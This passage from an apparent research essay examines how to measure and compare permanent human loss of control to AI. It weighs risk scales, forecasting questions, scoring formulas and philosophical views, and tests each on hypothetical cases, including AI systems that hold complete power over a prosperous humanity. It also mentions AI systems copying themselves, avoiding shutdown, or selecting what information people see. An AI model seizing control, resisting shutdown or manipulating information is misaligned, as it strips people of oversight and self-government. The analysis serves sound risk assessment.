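- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

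Eight of the twelve scenarios were Bounded. The other four were Strict, and all four ended in extinction.

It isn't clear which grade fits a population that survives without power. Case A is permanent, which rules out Bounded and suggests Strict. Stix and colleagues also describe the lower edge of Strict as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. But elsewhere they limit Strict loss of control to extinction, and in a footnote they exclude human disempowerment from the scope of the work because it is too uncertain.

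Their measurements would exclude case A in any event. The playbook has two axes: severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues used economic cost to stand for both, and gave each scenario the same estimate on both axes. The formula is

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

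so extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100, and the $1.4 billion limit scores 62. Because the two scores are always equal, the graph cannot show an outcome that is mild but permanent, or terrible but brief. People in case A are five times as rich as today. Their economic loss is below zero, and a negative number has no logarithm.

The logarithm also makes large differences look small. If losing 1% of humanity costs $5.5 trillion, which is 1% of the figure for extinction, then Case E scores 86 and extinction scores 100.

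Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best proxy, and mention measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives. Those would not help with case A either, since its people are healthy and may be content. Scoring persistence separately would help more, for example by estimating how likely people are to regain influence within a century. Case A would then get the highest possible persistence score, however severe people judged it to be.

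Case B would not count at all on a scale based on the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which is one of the four definitions the playbook uses. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, but the twelve operators in case B have full control of their systems.

### Writing the outcome as a forecasting question

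Forecasters need a question that somebody can eventually settle. "Will humanity lose control?" is too vague to settle, because two judges could look at the same society in 2100 and disagree about the answer.

AI Impacts, a research group, avoided the problem by leaving the judgement to respondents. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, it asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A second group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen through one particular cause than through any cause, so the wording evidently affected the answers a great deal.

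These answers also don't give a separate figure for disempowerment. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and disempowerment no chance answers 5%, and so does one who believes the reverse. The word "similarly" adds another difficulty, because someone who expects case A but considers it much less bad than extinction should leave it out of the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute used stricter definitions in a study in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. By the end of the study, the median worried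 participant gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

This definition is exact, but checking it would take a million years. It covers the first two of Ord's three categories, extinction and collapse, and leaves out the third, a lasting dystopia. All five test cases would count as "no".

A second question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction, a 50% fall in population, or a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups were much closer here, but the question changed both the outcomes and the period, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

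A threshold of well-being below 4 out of 10 can include a terrible future in which most people survive. As a test for lost influence, it can miss a real loss, because people in case A might rate their lives at 8. It can also indicate a loss that hasn't happened, because people who governed themselves badly after an AI accident might rate their lives at 3 while keeping all their power.

In its most direct question about control, the institute asked participants when they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force" that determines the future. To meet the question's definition, the gap in power between AI and humans also had to be at least as large as the gap between humans and other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

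A reader of the study on an online forum found these dates hard to interpret. The reader asked whether the statement would be true if people deferred to AI advisers that really represented their interests, if they gradually enhanced themselves until they became artificial intelligences, or if they carefully chose aligned AI successors to manage their resources. The reader suggested asking instead when AI systems would be as far ahead of today's humans in ability as humans are ahead of field mice.

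That question would be easier to agree on, but it concerns what AI systems can do. Bales's distinction between power-to and power-over applies here, because very capable systems might still do what people tell them. The original wording at least compares the power of AI with that of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that some participants would not consider it bad for AI to be the primary force, and that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures.

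The table shows how these scales and questions would classify the test cases.

| Case | MIT level | Playbook grade | Well-being below 4 out of 10 | AI as the primary force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 5 | Strict, or none | Probably not | Yes |
| B | 5 | None, since operators keep control | Depends on how everyone else lives | No, if the twelve really command |
| C | 1 | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, beyond Earth |
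| D | 1 | None | Probably not | Unclear, since people can overrule AI |
| E | 5 | Bounded, if AI caused it | Possibly, for some years | No |

### Questions about early warnings

Forecasters can also ask about smaller events that might come before a loss of control. For its Conditional Trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk. One concerned "administrative disempowerment". Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a slightly edited version called *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The answer is "yes" if credible sources report at least one of the following by 2030.

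| What AI systems restrict | Who or what has to be affected | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assets | At least 1% of a country's population, who lose access to all or a non-trivial part of their assets | A year or more |
| Financial assets | Domestic holders of assets worth at least 0.5% of a country's GDP | A year or more |
| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election |
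| Travel and movement | More than 3% of a country's residents | At least 3 months |
| Internet access, or access to lawful parts of it | More than 10% of a country's population | At least 3 months |
| Housing or employment of a certain type or in a certain area, by law | More than 5% of a country's citizens | At least a year |

The two rows on assets belong to a single criterion, so there are five criteria in total. The question lists some existing restrictions for comparison. Laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting affect about 2.5% of the voting-age population in the United States, half the threshold. About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry, which can limit where they live. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime.

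Traders on Manifold put the chance at 34%, though with very little money at stake. One trader objected that the criteria were far from what most people would call "administrative disempowerment", a term that sounded more like AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or force.

The objection is fair if the question is meant as a definition. A government that told an AI system to block lawful foreign news sites for 15% of its people for three months would meet the internet criterion, even though officials chose the policy and could end it. Case A might never meet any of the criteria, because AI systems with complete control don't need to freeze anyone's account. It is also unclear when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction, and the decision share has the same problem of determining who has effective control.

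An early warning has to change what a well-informed person expects, but it doesn't have to resemble the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event that is 20% likely. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The participant learns something either way, although the average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%.

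In the study with 22 participants, one of the best questions for settling the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7.

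Another approach is to forecast an indicator that political scientists already measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Eight of them are democracies now. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same, but the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight would become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Existing democracy data could settle this question on time. Like those data, the question could detect case B but would probably miss case A.

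### Combining the indicators

An analyst can also build a score from the indicators themselves. Suppose that *x*ᵢ is the loss on indicator *i*, from 0 (no loss compared with today) to 1 (complete loss), and that the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Three simple rules are

weighted mean = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

geometric mean = Π *x*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ

maximum = the largest *x*ᵢ

The weighted mean adds the losses, so a low loss can offset a high one. The geometric mean multiplies them (Π means "multiply together"), so a single zero makes the score zero. The maximum counts only the worst indicator, as the MIT survey does for its ten kinds of harm.

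The next table uses four equally weighted indicators. It assumes that political influence falls by 80% during the breakdown in case E and excludes the one disagreement in ten that people lose in case D.

| Case | Decisions | Income or resources | Political | Irreversibility | Mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| B, everyone but the twelve | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
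| C, Earth only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, all resources | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.95 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three rules agree on cases A and B, where every indicator is high, but they give different scores for case D. Case D involves no permanent disempowerment, so its score should be 0. The geometric mean gives 0, while the other two rules give 0.34 and 0.95.

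The geometric mean still isn't a good general rule. Suppose the AI systems in case A gave people all of the economy's income. The income loss would fall to 0, and so would the geometric mean, although people would still have no influence and no way to regain it. The mean would be 0.74. If the systems then kept 1% of the income for themselves, the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 0.31. A score that changes so much after such a small shift in income is hard to use, particularly when nobody can measure income shares that precisely.

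The four indicators play different roles. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose influence and cannot regain it, so it makes sense to multiply those two indicators. Income and the share of decisions are only evidence about influence, so a zero on either should not reduce the combined score to zero. Irreversibility is not itself a loss, so including it in a mean gives odd results. A society that had permanently given up something trivial would score 1 on irreversibility, and its mean would be at least 0.25.

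Using the maximum score as the overall grade prevents good results from hiding a bad one. But the grade can then depend entirely on the least reliable indicator, and adding indicators can raise the grade but never lower it. If an analyst has ten indicators, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a complete loss, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### Depth, people and duration

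Another rule multiplies the depth of a loss by the number of people affected and the number of years it lasts, giving a score in person-years of lost influence. If depth means political loss and the population stays at eight billion, case E scores 0.8 × 8 billion × 20 years = 128 billion person-years, and case D scores zero.

Case A lasts forever, so its total is infinite unless the analyst sets a cutoff. Over 100 years it is 800 billion person-years, about six times as much as case E. Over 1,000 years it is 8,000 billion, about 63 times as much. Case A is larger than case E over both periods, but the ratio depends on the cutoff.

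The definition of depth also matters. If depth were the average of the losses in decisions, income and political influence, case D would have a depth of 0.45. Over 1,000 years, that would come to 3,600 billion person-years. This is about 84 times as much as case E under the same definition, even though people in case D could take back everything they had lost, while the institutions in case E had collapsed.

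Multiplying also treats the depth of the loss and the number of people affected as interchangeable. If everyone loses half of their influence, the total is the same as if four billion people lose all of it and the rest lose none. In the second case, the people who kept their influence might help the others recover theirs, or they might be the ones who took it.

### Weights and double counting

Case A scores at least as high as case D on all four indicators, so its mean can't be lower than D's under any set of weights. The order of cases D and E, however, depends on the weights. With equal weights, D scores 0.34 and E scores 0.20. If political influence has a weight of one half and the other three indicators share the rest equally, D scores 0.23 and E scores 0.40.

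The weights in an averaged score determine how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a 10-point gain in income cancels out a 10-point loss of political influence. Few people who worry about disempowerment would accept that trade, since comfort without influence is the outcome they are worried about. Asking experts to choose the weights would not settle whether the trade is acceptable.

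Double counting can change the weights without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst adds three more indicators to case D, for the shares of corporate decisions, court rulings and security operations that AI systems handle, and each shows a loss of 0.95. The mean rises from 0.34 to 0.60 although nothing in case D has changed. The score now has four indicators of delegation and only one for each of the other kinds.

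One remedy for double counting is to average similar indicators first and then combine the groups. Dropping every indicator that usually moves with another would remove useful information. Political influence and the share of decisions humans make may fall together in most societies, but they separate in case D, and a measure needs both to distinguish it from case A. Multiplying a score that already includes irreversibility by the number of years also counts permanence twice.

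An analyst can also publish the indicators side by side without combining them. *Tracking AI Influence* does this with a dashboard of key indicators and recent news, which is meant to warn of societies that "function efficiently, but no longer for human ends". Such societies would look healthy in many ordinary statistics. Readers learn much more about case D from a profile of 0.95, 0.4, 0 and 0 than from a mean of 0.34, which could equally describe a society that had lost about a third on every indicator. They will still combine the figures mentally, though, and may give most weight to the most alarming one.

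### Thresholds

A grade also needs cut-offs. For example, permanent disempowerment could mean that people have lost at least 90% of their political influence and have at most a 10% chance of regaining it within a century. This rule measures the loss separately from the chance of recovery, and it classifies cases A, B, D and E correctly if the twelve operators in case B are excluded. The classification of case C still depends on what "civilization" includes.

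Small errors can change the grade when an estimate is near a cut-off. If the estimated loss is 92%, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the true loss has about a 66% chance of being above 90%. Publishing that probability would be more honest than publishing the grade alone. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that small changes to their descriptions of the levels could move some risks across the 10% chance of catastrophe they use as a reference point for comparing risks.

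Their scale also has no grade for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a trial with six experts, they raised the lowest loss that counts as catastrophic from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion.

Thresholds set country by country can miss a loss that is spread widely. Under the first criterion for administrative disempowerment, AI systems that cut off 4,000 people from their savings in a country of 400,000, or 1% of the population, would count. If the systems cut off 0.9% of the population in every country, about 72 million people would lose access to their savings, but that part of the criterion would not be met. A measure for humanity as a whole therefore needs a worldwide threshold as well as national ones.

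## Whether loss of control and deaths can share one scale

A worldwide threshold could show whether people had permanently lost their influence, but not whether case A, in which nobody dies, is worse than case E, in which 80 million people die and the survivors' institutions recover. Comparing the two cases requires a common scale that measures both loss of control and deaths.

An analyst could put loss of control and deaths on one scale in at least four ways: by adopting the equivalences governments already use, by converting lost control into lost years of life, by asking what people would give up to stay free, or by estimating how much of the future's value each outcome destroys. Some philosophers doubt that any such scale could work.

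### How governments grade democracy and deaths

Some governments already assess harm to democracy and deaths together, reasoning that officials with limited budgets have to compare very different emergencies. The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*, a Dutch government-wide risk analysis, covers interference with democracy alongside infectious diseases and natural disasters, and presents its overall results in a risk diagram.

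The scoring rules come from Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a guide by a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services. The guide sorts each kind of harm into five classes. For democracy, assessors judge whether structural harm is absent, limited or major in each of five areas: political representation, public administration, public order and security, independent courts, and constitutional rights.

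| Class | Deaths | Harm to democracy (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Under 10 | Limited harm to one or two areas |
| Substantial | 10 to 100 | Limited harm to three or four areas |
| Serious | 100 to 1,000 | One or two areas, at least one with major harm |
| Very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | Three areas, at least two with major harm |
| Catastrophic | Over 10,000 | All five areas, at least three with major harm |

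The loss of an entire democracy therefore falls in the same class as 10,001 deaths, but the two are not necessarily equal, because the top class has no upper limit. Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid also explains that the criteria for social and political stability, unlike those for deaths or costs, are meant to predict consequences for society and do not use measurable units. Turning the classes into one score requires weights, which an earlier version of the Dutch method used along with several preference profiles and sensitivity tests.

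Duration has only a small effect on the democracy score. Limited harm moves up one class if it lasts more than half a year in every affected area, but permanent harm gets the same score as harm that lasts seven months. In case A, assessors who saw that parliament and the ministries no longer decided anything might record major harm to two areas. That would put case A in the middle class, the same class as an event that kills 100 to 1,000 people. If they also recorded major harm to the courts and the police, case A would move to the top class.

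Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection also treats democracy as a separate category. It lists democratic values and the capacity to govern as one of five things that society should protect, alongside life and health, nature and culture, the economy, and social stability.

*Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) describes how the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) converts twelve kinds of damage into francs and adds them up. The prices roughly represent what society would pay to reduce each kind of damage by one unit. None of the twelve is damage to democracy itself. The closest are loss of trust in the state, foreign occupation of Swiss territory, and restrictions on public order and security.

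| Harm | Price in francs | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million | 1 |
| Restricted order and security, for one person for one day | 500 | 1/14,800 |
| Lasting, possibly irreversible loss of trust in the state | 87 billion | About 11,800 |
| Long occupation of a significant part of the country | 87 billion | About 11,800 |

BABS has no units for trust or occupation, so experts choose a class from a written description, and BABS gives that class the same value in francs as the matching class of financial damage. The figure of 87 billion francs comes from this matching, not from a study of what self-government is worth. It stays the same whether an occupation lasts ten years or forever.

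These prices imply very different values for similar losses. If a death takes away 40 years of life, the Swiss price of a life-year is 185,000 francs. A year of restricted order and security is priced at 182,500 francs per person, which makes it almost as bad as losing a year of life. But 87 billion francs spread over about 9 million residents is a one-off cost of 9,700 francs each, the price of only 19 days of restricted order. The daily price was probably meant for short emergencies, not for a loss that lasts for generations.

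An older Swiss method from BABS also gave extra weight to large disasters, multiplying the monetary value of the harm by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 depending on the size of the event. Under such a rule, a sudden coup could have its harm multiplied by 100, while a long series of small handovers of control with the same total effect might get no extra weight.

Official scales have the advantage that many experts have used them and anyone can inspect the rules. But agreement on an exchange rate doesn't show that the rate is right. MIT FutureTech made a similar choice when it put over a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in on the same level. Official scales may also miss a loss of control altogether. If people in case A trusted their AI-run government more than any earlier one, the Swiss method would record no loss of trust.

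### Years lived without control

Health economists compare illnesses with deaths by converting both into lost years of healthy life. The same approach could work for control if living without it makes each year worse by some fraction *w*, and if these losses add up across people and years. Weighting the previous section's person-years (*N* people for *T* years) by *w* then gives the loss in life-years:

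*w* × *N* × *T*

If each person who dies in case E would have lived another 40 years, the deaths represent a loss of 80 million × 40 = 3.2 billion life-years. In case A, with 8 billion people and *w* = 0.01, the loss is equivalent to 80 million life-years every year, so it equals the loss in case E after 40 years. The table shows the result for other weights.

| *w* | Life-years lost per year in case A | Years until case A equals the deaths in case E | 100 years of case A, in deaths |
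|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 million | 4 | 2 billion |
| 0.01 | 80 million | 40 | 200 million |
| 0.001 | 8 million | 400 | 20 million |
| 0 | 0 | Never | 0 |

People in case E also lose influence for a time. If they lose 80% of it for 20 years, as the previous section assumed, that is equivalent to losing all of it for 16 years. When this loss is included, the cases become equal after about 56 years instead of 40 with *w* = 0.01, and after about 416 years instead of 400 with *w* = 0.001.

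The calculation also works for losses that might end. Under the simple restoration model, a 1% yearly chance of regaining influence means an average wait of 100 years, which is equivalent to losing 8 billion life-years if *w* = 0.01.

The comparison depends on *w*, which no study has measured directly. One way to interpret *w* is as the share of their remaining life people would give up to live in a society that controls its own future. For someone with 40 years left, *w* = 0.01 means giving up about five months, and *w* = 0.001 means about two weeks. *w* can also be compared with the weights given to illnesses. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm from hundreds of conditions, has given mild hearing loss a weight of about 0.01. Some readers will find it absurd to equate humanity's loss of control over its future with mild hearing loss. Others may point out that most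 people today have almost no personal influence over civilization and rarely seem to suffer from it.

Evidence on happiness doesn't settle the matter. In 2000, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported that Swiss residents were happier in cantons with more direct democracy. Foreigners, who could not vote in national referendums, benefited less than citizens, which suggested that taking part had some value beyond producing better policies. But in 2008, David Dorn, Justina Fischer and colleagues found no robust relationship between direct democracy and happiness in newer Swiss data once they accounted for language and religion. Both studies also compared places where people had more or less say, and neither covered people who had permanently lost all influence.

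The weight could even be negative, because people in case A are five times as rich as today and may be healthier. Suppose losing control makes each year 1% worse and prosperity makes it 5% better. The net weight is then −0.04, and case A adds 320 million life-years every year, as much as preventing 8 million deaths. An analyst could exclude the gains, as national risk assessments usually do, but would then be measuring one kind of harm rather than overall welfare.

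A welfare scale can therefore rank a permanent loss of control as an improvement. That result is correct if control matters only because it helps people live well, but the scale leaves out any value that control has in itself. Raising *w* to include that value would require a moral judgement that no measurement of welfare can supply.

Adding up small losses is also controversial. With *w* = 0.001, each person loses the equivalent of less than nine hours a year. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and argued that it would be wrong to leave him there so that millions of viewers could see the end of a World Cup match. On this view, no number of tiny losses can justify a severe harm to one person. The objection is weaker if each person's loss is large, and it is unclear whether a permanent loss of collective control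 is a tiny loss for each of billions of people or one enormous loss that they share.

### What people give up for freedom

An analyst could infer the weight from people's choices instead of setting it directly, on the premise that those choices show what freedom is worth to them. In *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011), David Abrams and Chris Rohlfs used data from a Philadelphia experiment in which some judges followed new guidelines for setting bail. By comparing how often defendants paid at different bail amounts, they estimated that a typical defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

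That is about $11 a day. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a rough figure for the United States, and each death takes away 40 years of life, a day of life is worth about $685. A day in jail would then be only 1.6% worse than a day of freedom, which few people would accept about their own lives. Many defendants are poor and cannot borrow, so the amount they pay reflects how much money they have as well as how much they want to be free. Jail also takes away personal liberty, which people in case A may keep in full.

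Migration involves a loss closer to the one in case A. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who cannot vote there, and many of them moved for higher pay. They evidently accept having no say in the government they live under. However, they usually keep their citizenship elsewhere and can go home, so we can learn little from their choices about how heavily people would weigh a loss that nobody can reverse.

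Researchers can ask people about liberty and lives directly. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many were willing to give up civil liberties for better public health, especially those who faced greater health risks themselves. This willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that people do not treat civil liberties as sacred. However, most of the restrictions were supposed to be temporary.

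A survey in Ukraine found much stronger resistance when the loss was political control of the country. In July 2022, Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between defence strategies. Respondents strongly preferred strategies that kept Ukraine politically independent, even when concessions would have reduced the expected number of deaths or the risk of a nuclear strike. An analyst who used these answers to estimate how many deaths people would accept to keep political control might get an extremely high number. But rule by an invader who is killing civilians is very different from rule by AI systems that make everyone rich.

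How much people value freedom seems to depend on who would take it away, for how long, and in exchange for what. An average across such different situations would be hard to interpret.

Preferences can also adapt to the loss. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot have. The third generation in case A might never have known anyone who took part in a real collective decision. If the loss had lasted so long that they would pay nothing to regain control, a scale based on their preferences would record no damage.

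An analyst could use people's preferences from before the loss of control, but those people would be guessing about a life they had never lived. Their preferences may also be easy to influence. Alsan and colleagues found that new information changed how much liberty people would trade for health, and an AI system with an interest in the result could choose which information people saw. A more defensible estimate would come from people who had lived under both arrangements and could discuss them without the rulers' involvement. But if the loss were permanent and worldwide, there might be no such people.

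### Lost future value

The fourth approach measures each outcome by its effect on the value of the whole future. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and an existential eucatastrophe as an event that makes that value much higher. Deaths and loss of control can then share a scale because both are measured by how much they change the future's expected value.

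Suppose people expect the future to be 40% as good as the best achievable future. The result for case A depends on what its AI rulers do with their power.

| What the AI rulers do | Value of the future | Change from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Use most resources for things of no value | 2% | 95% loss |
| Achieve about as much good as people would have | 40% | No change |
| Achieve more good than people would have | 60% | 50% gain |

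People have no influence in any of these futures, yet the scores range from a near-total loss to a large gain. The same applies to the twelve operators in case B. In case C, almost all of the score depends on what AI systems do with the 99% of resources that humans don't control.

The deaths in case E add very little to its score if civilization recovers fully. If 100 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, 80 million deaths are less than 0.0001% of those lives. Case E would score much higher if the disaster left lasting damage, such as a worse political system after the recovery.

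Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025), mainly by William MacAskill, apply similar reasoning to the difference between surviving and flourishing. A simplified version multiplies the probability that people survive by the value of the future if they do. With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best possible, the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%. On these assumptions, the gain from improving the future is 36 times the gain from ensuring survival.

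In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future close to the best possible may be a narrow target, because a single moral mistake could lose a society most of the available value. If so, keeping humans in control would not guarantee a good future, but it would still matter if people who had influence were more likely to notice and correct their mistakes. Control would then have value as a means of correcting mistakes, and that value would fall to zero once somebody else was at least as good at finding and correcting them.

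The scale therefore depends on what makes a future good, which is one of the least settled questions in philosophy. It also requires estimates over periods far longer than anyone can predict. Because the definition uses expected value, an analyst who wants to measure severity alone must first specify what the rulers will do. A scale whose maximum is extinction also cannot score outcomes that people judge to be worse.

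### The case against a common scale

Each of these scales assumes that one outcome must be better than the other unless they are equal. Joseph Raz rejected this assumption in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

A small change can test whether two cases are equally bad. Suppose someone can't say whether case A or case E is worse. If the two were equally bad, reducing the deaths in case E from 80 million to 79 million would make case A worse. But the person may be just as unsure as before, even though saving a million lives is an improvement. No pair of numbers can represent that judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

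Raz also described cases in which refusing to trade something is part of valuing it properly. Someone who would give up a friend's company for the right sum does not fully understand friendship. People who refuse to sell their vote may have a similar attitude to self-government. If so, recording their survey answer of "no amount" as an infinite price would be a mistake, because they are refusing to put a price on their vote.

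Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that options like these can still be comparable through a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better, worse and equal. In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is clearly more creative, but both are more creative than a bad artist, so their creativity can be compared. Similarly, most people would presumably consider the permanent loss of everyone's influence worse than eight deaths, and the death of almost everyone worse than case A. Neither outcome may be worse across a wide range of death tolls between those extremes.

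John Broome has suggested that such hard cases may be due to vagueness, since "better than" may have no sharp boundary. Or people may not know which outcome is worse. In either case, a single exchange rate would look more precise than the judgements behind it.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. On this view, the AI systems' generosity in case A does not reduce the loss of freedom, so a scale cannot measure that loss by people's welfare or satisfaction.

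Non-domination may also change the assessment of case D. People there reverse the decisions they dislike, but they would still be dominated if the AI systems could stop complying whenever they chose. They would be free in Pettit's sense only if they had their own means of keeping the systems in check. It is also unclear whether an AI system is the kind of agent that can dominate anyone. A storm can limit people's options without dominating them, and the same may be true of some AI systems.

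Pettit's theory still allows a common scale. He treats non-domination as a goal that governments should promote and accepts that people can have more or less of it, so a government could weigh it against other goals. The theory mainly shows that an analyst who weighs non-domination this way should measure power even when nobody has used it.

Other philosophers hold that certain rights should not be traded at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave basic liberties, including political ones, priority over economic gains once a society has reasonably favourable conditions. A ranking with this strict priority would place case A below today's world no matter how rich its people became. Rawls was not comparing liberty with deaths, and extending his rule to deaths would imply that even a slight permanent loss of political liberty is worse than any number of deaths.

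Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as goals to maximise. If he is right, a government might not be allowed to hand its citizens' political rights to an AI system even to prevent the 80 million deaths in case E. But a rule about what governments may do doesn't determine how bad an outcome is. So someone could consistently believe that case E is worse than case A, but that no government may impose case A to prevent case E.

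### Three quantities instead of one

Sienicki and Sienicki propose describing a future by three quantities in a list, or vector:

(*S*, *C*, *H*)

*S* is biological survival, *C* is civilizational capacity, and *H* is meaningful human agency. The three do not have to share a scale, and the vector is not a numerical measure of severity. It also does not show whether a loss is permanent, so Sienicki and Sienicki want separate information about whether people could restore what they lost. The next table gives this information for the test cases.

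| Case | Survival | Civilizational capacity | Human agency | Restoration of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone | Far above today's | None | Impossible |
| B, everyone but the twelve | Everyone | Not specified | None | Impossible |
| C | Everyone | At least today's | As today on Earth, none elsewhere | Impossible elsewhere |
| D | Everyone | Not specified | High | Nothing to restore |
| E | 99% | Falls, then recovers | Falls, then recovers | Complete within 20 years |

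Readers of the table couldn't mistake a rich society for one that governs itself, or a low death count for a good outcome. But reporting each quantity in the vector still involves difficult choices. For example, *H* doesn't show how influence is distributed, so case B needs separate entries for the operators and for everyone else.

Combining probabilities requires similar care. Suppose that, after some hazardous event, people have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of avoiding permanent loss of agency. If the three outcomes are independent, multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of avoiding all of them, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that they may not be. Depending on how much the outcomes overlap, the true chance could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

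### Priorities and partial rankings

A government that scores risks as a vector still has to decide where to spend its next billion dollars. RIVM's *Nationale Risicobeoordeling 6* (2019), an earlier Dutch assessment, measured every scenario with the same fixed method partly so that policymakers could set priorities. Anyone who sets priorities seems to be making a trade-off, even if they don't write it down.

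Suppose two programmes cost the same. One lowers the probability of case E by 0.1 percentage points, and the other lowers the probability of case A by 0.01 points. If a government wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible and funds the second programme, it is treating case A as at least ten times as bad as case E. If it funds the first, it is treating case A as at most ten times as bad. Several such choices could narrow the range of this ratio, and could also reveal that the government's decisions contradict each other. Publishing the implied ratio would let citizens challenge it.

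Governments have to choose between programmes, but their choices don't show that they already have an exchange rate between loss of control and deaths. A minister may fund a programme because it is ready to start, because voters understand it, or because the law requires it. When two options are on a par, choosing one doesn't show that it is better. But if a government treats options as incomparable, a series of steps that each look acceptable can leave it with something clearly worse than it started with. It could replace programme X with programme Y because neither is better, then replace Y with a weaker version of X for the same reason.

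Partial rankings are a compromise that requires no exchange rate between deaths and control. An analyst ranks one outcome as worse than another only if it is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one.

| Comparison | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | A is worse | Nobody dies in either, but only people in A permanently lose their influence |
| E and D | E is worse | People die and institutions break down only in E |
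| A and A with 80 million deaths | The version with deaths is worse | The loss of control is the same |
| A and E | No ranking | A has the greater loss of control, and E has the deaths |

A partial ranking is enough to show that two earlier results are mistakes. The decision share gave cases A and D the same score, and some of the combined scores in the previous section ranked case D as more severe than case E. A partial ranking also gives a government a reason to prefer any policy that reduces the risk of one outcome without raising the risk of another.

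Ranking A against E requires some agreement about weights, but people don't always have to agree on a single number. Suppose everyone accepts that *w* is between 0.001 and 0.01. Under every weight in that range, a loss of control like the one in case A is less bad than E if it ends within about 56 years, and worse if it lasts more than about 416 years. These figures include the temporary loss of influence in case E. For durations in between, the ranking depends on the exact weight.

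Because case A is permanent, it eventually becomes worse than case E for any weight *w* above zero, provided the population survives and later years count as much as earlier ones. Whether *w* is above zero then matters much more than its size. People who disagree about whether *w* is 0.001 or 0.01 can still agree on which case is worse, but someone who thinks prosperity fully makes up for lost control cannot agree with them.

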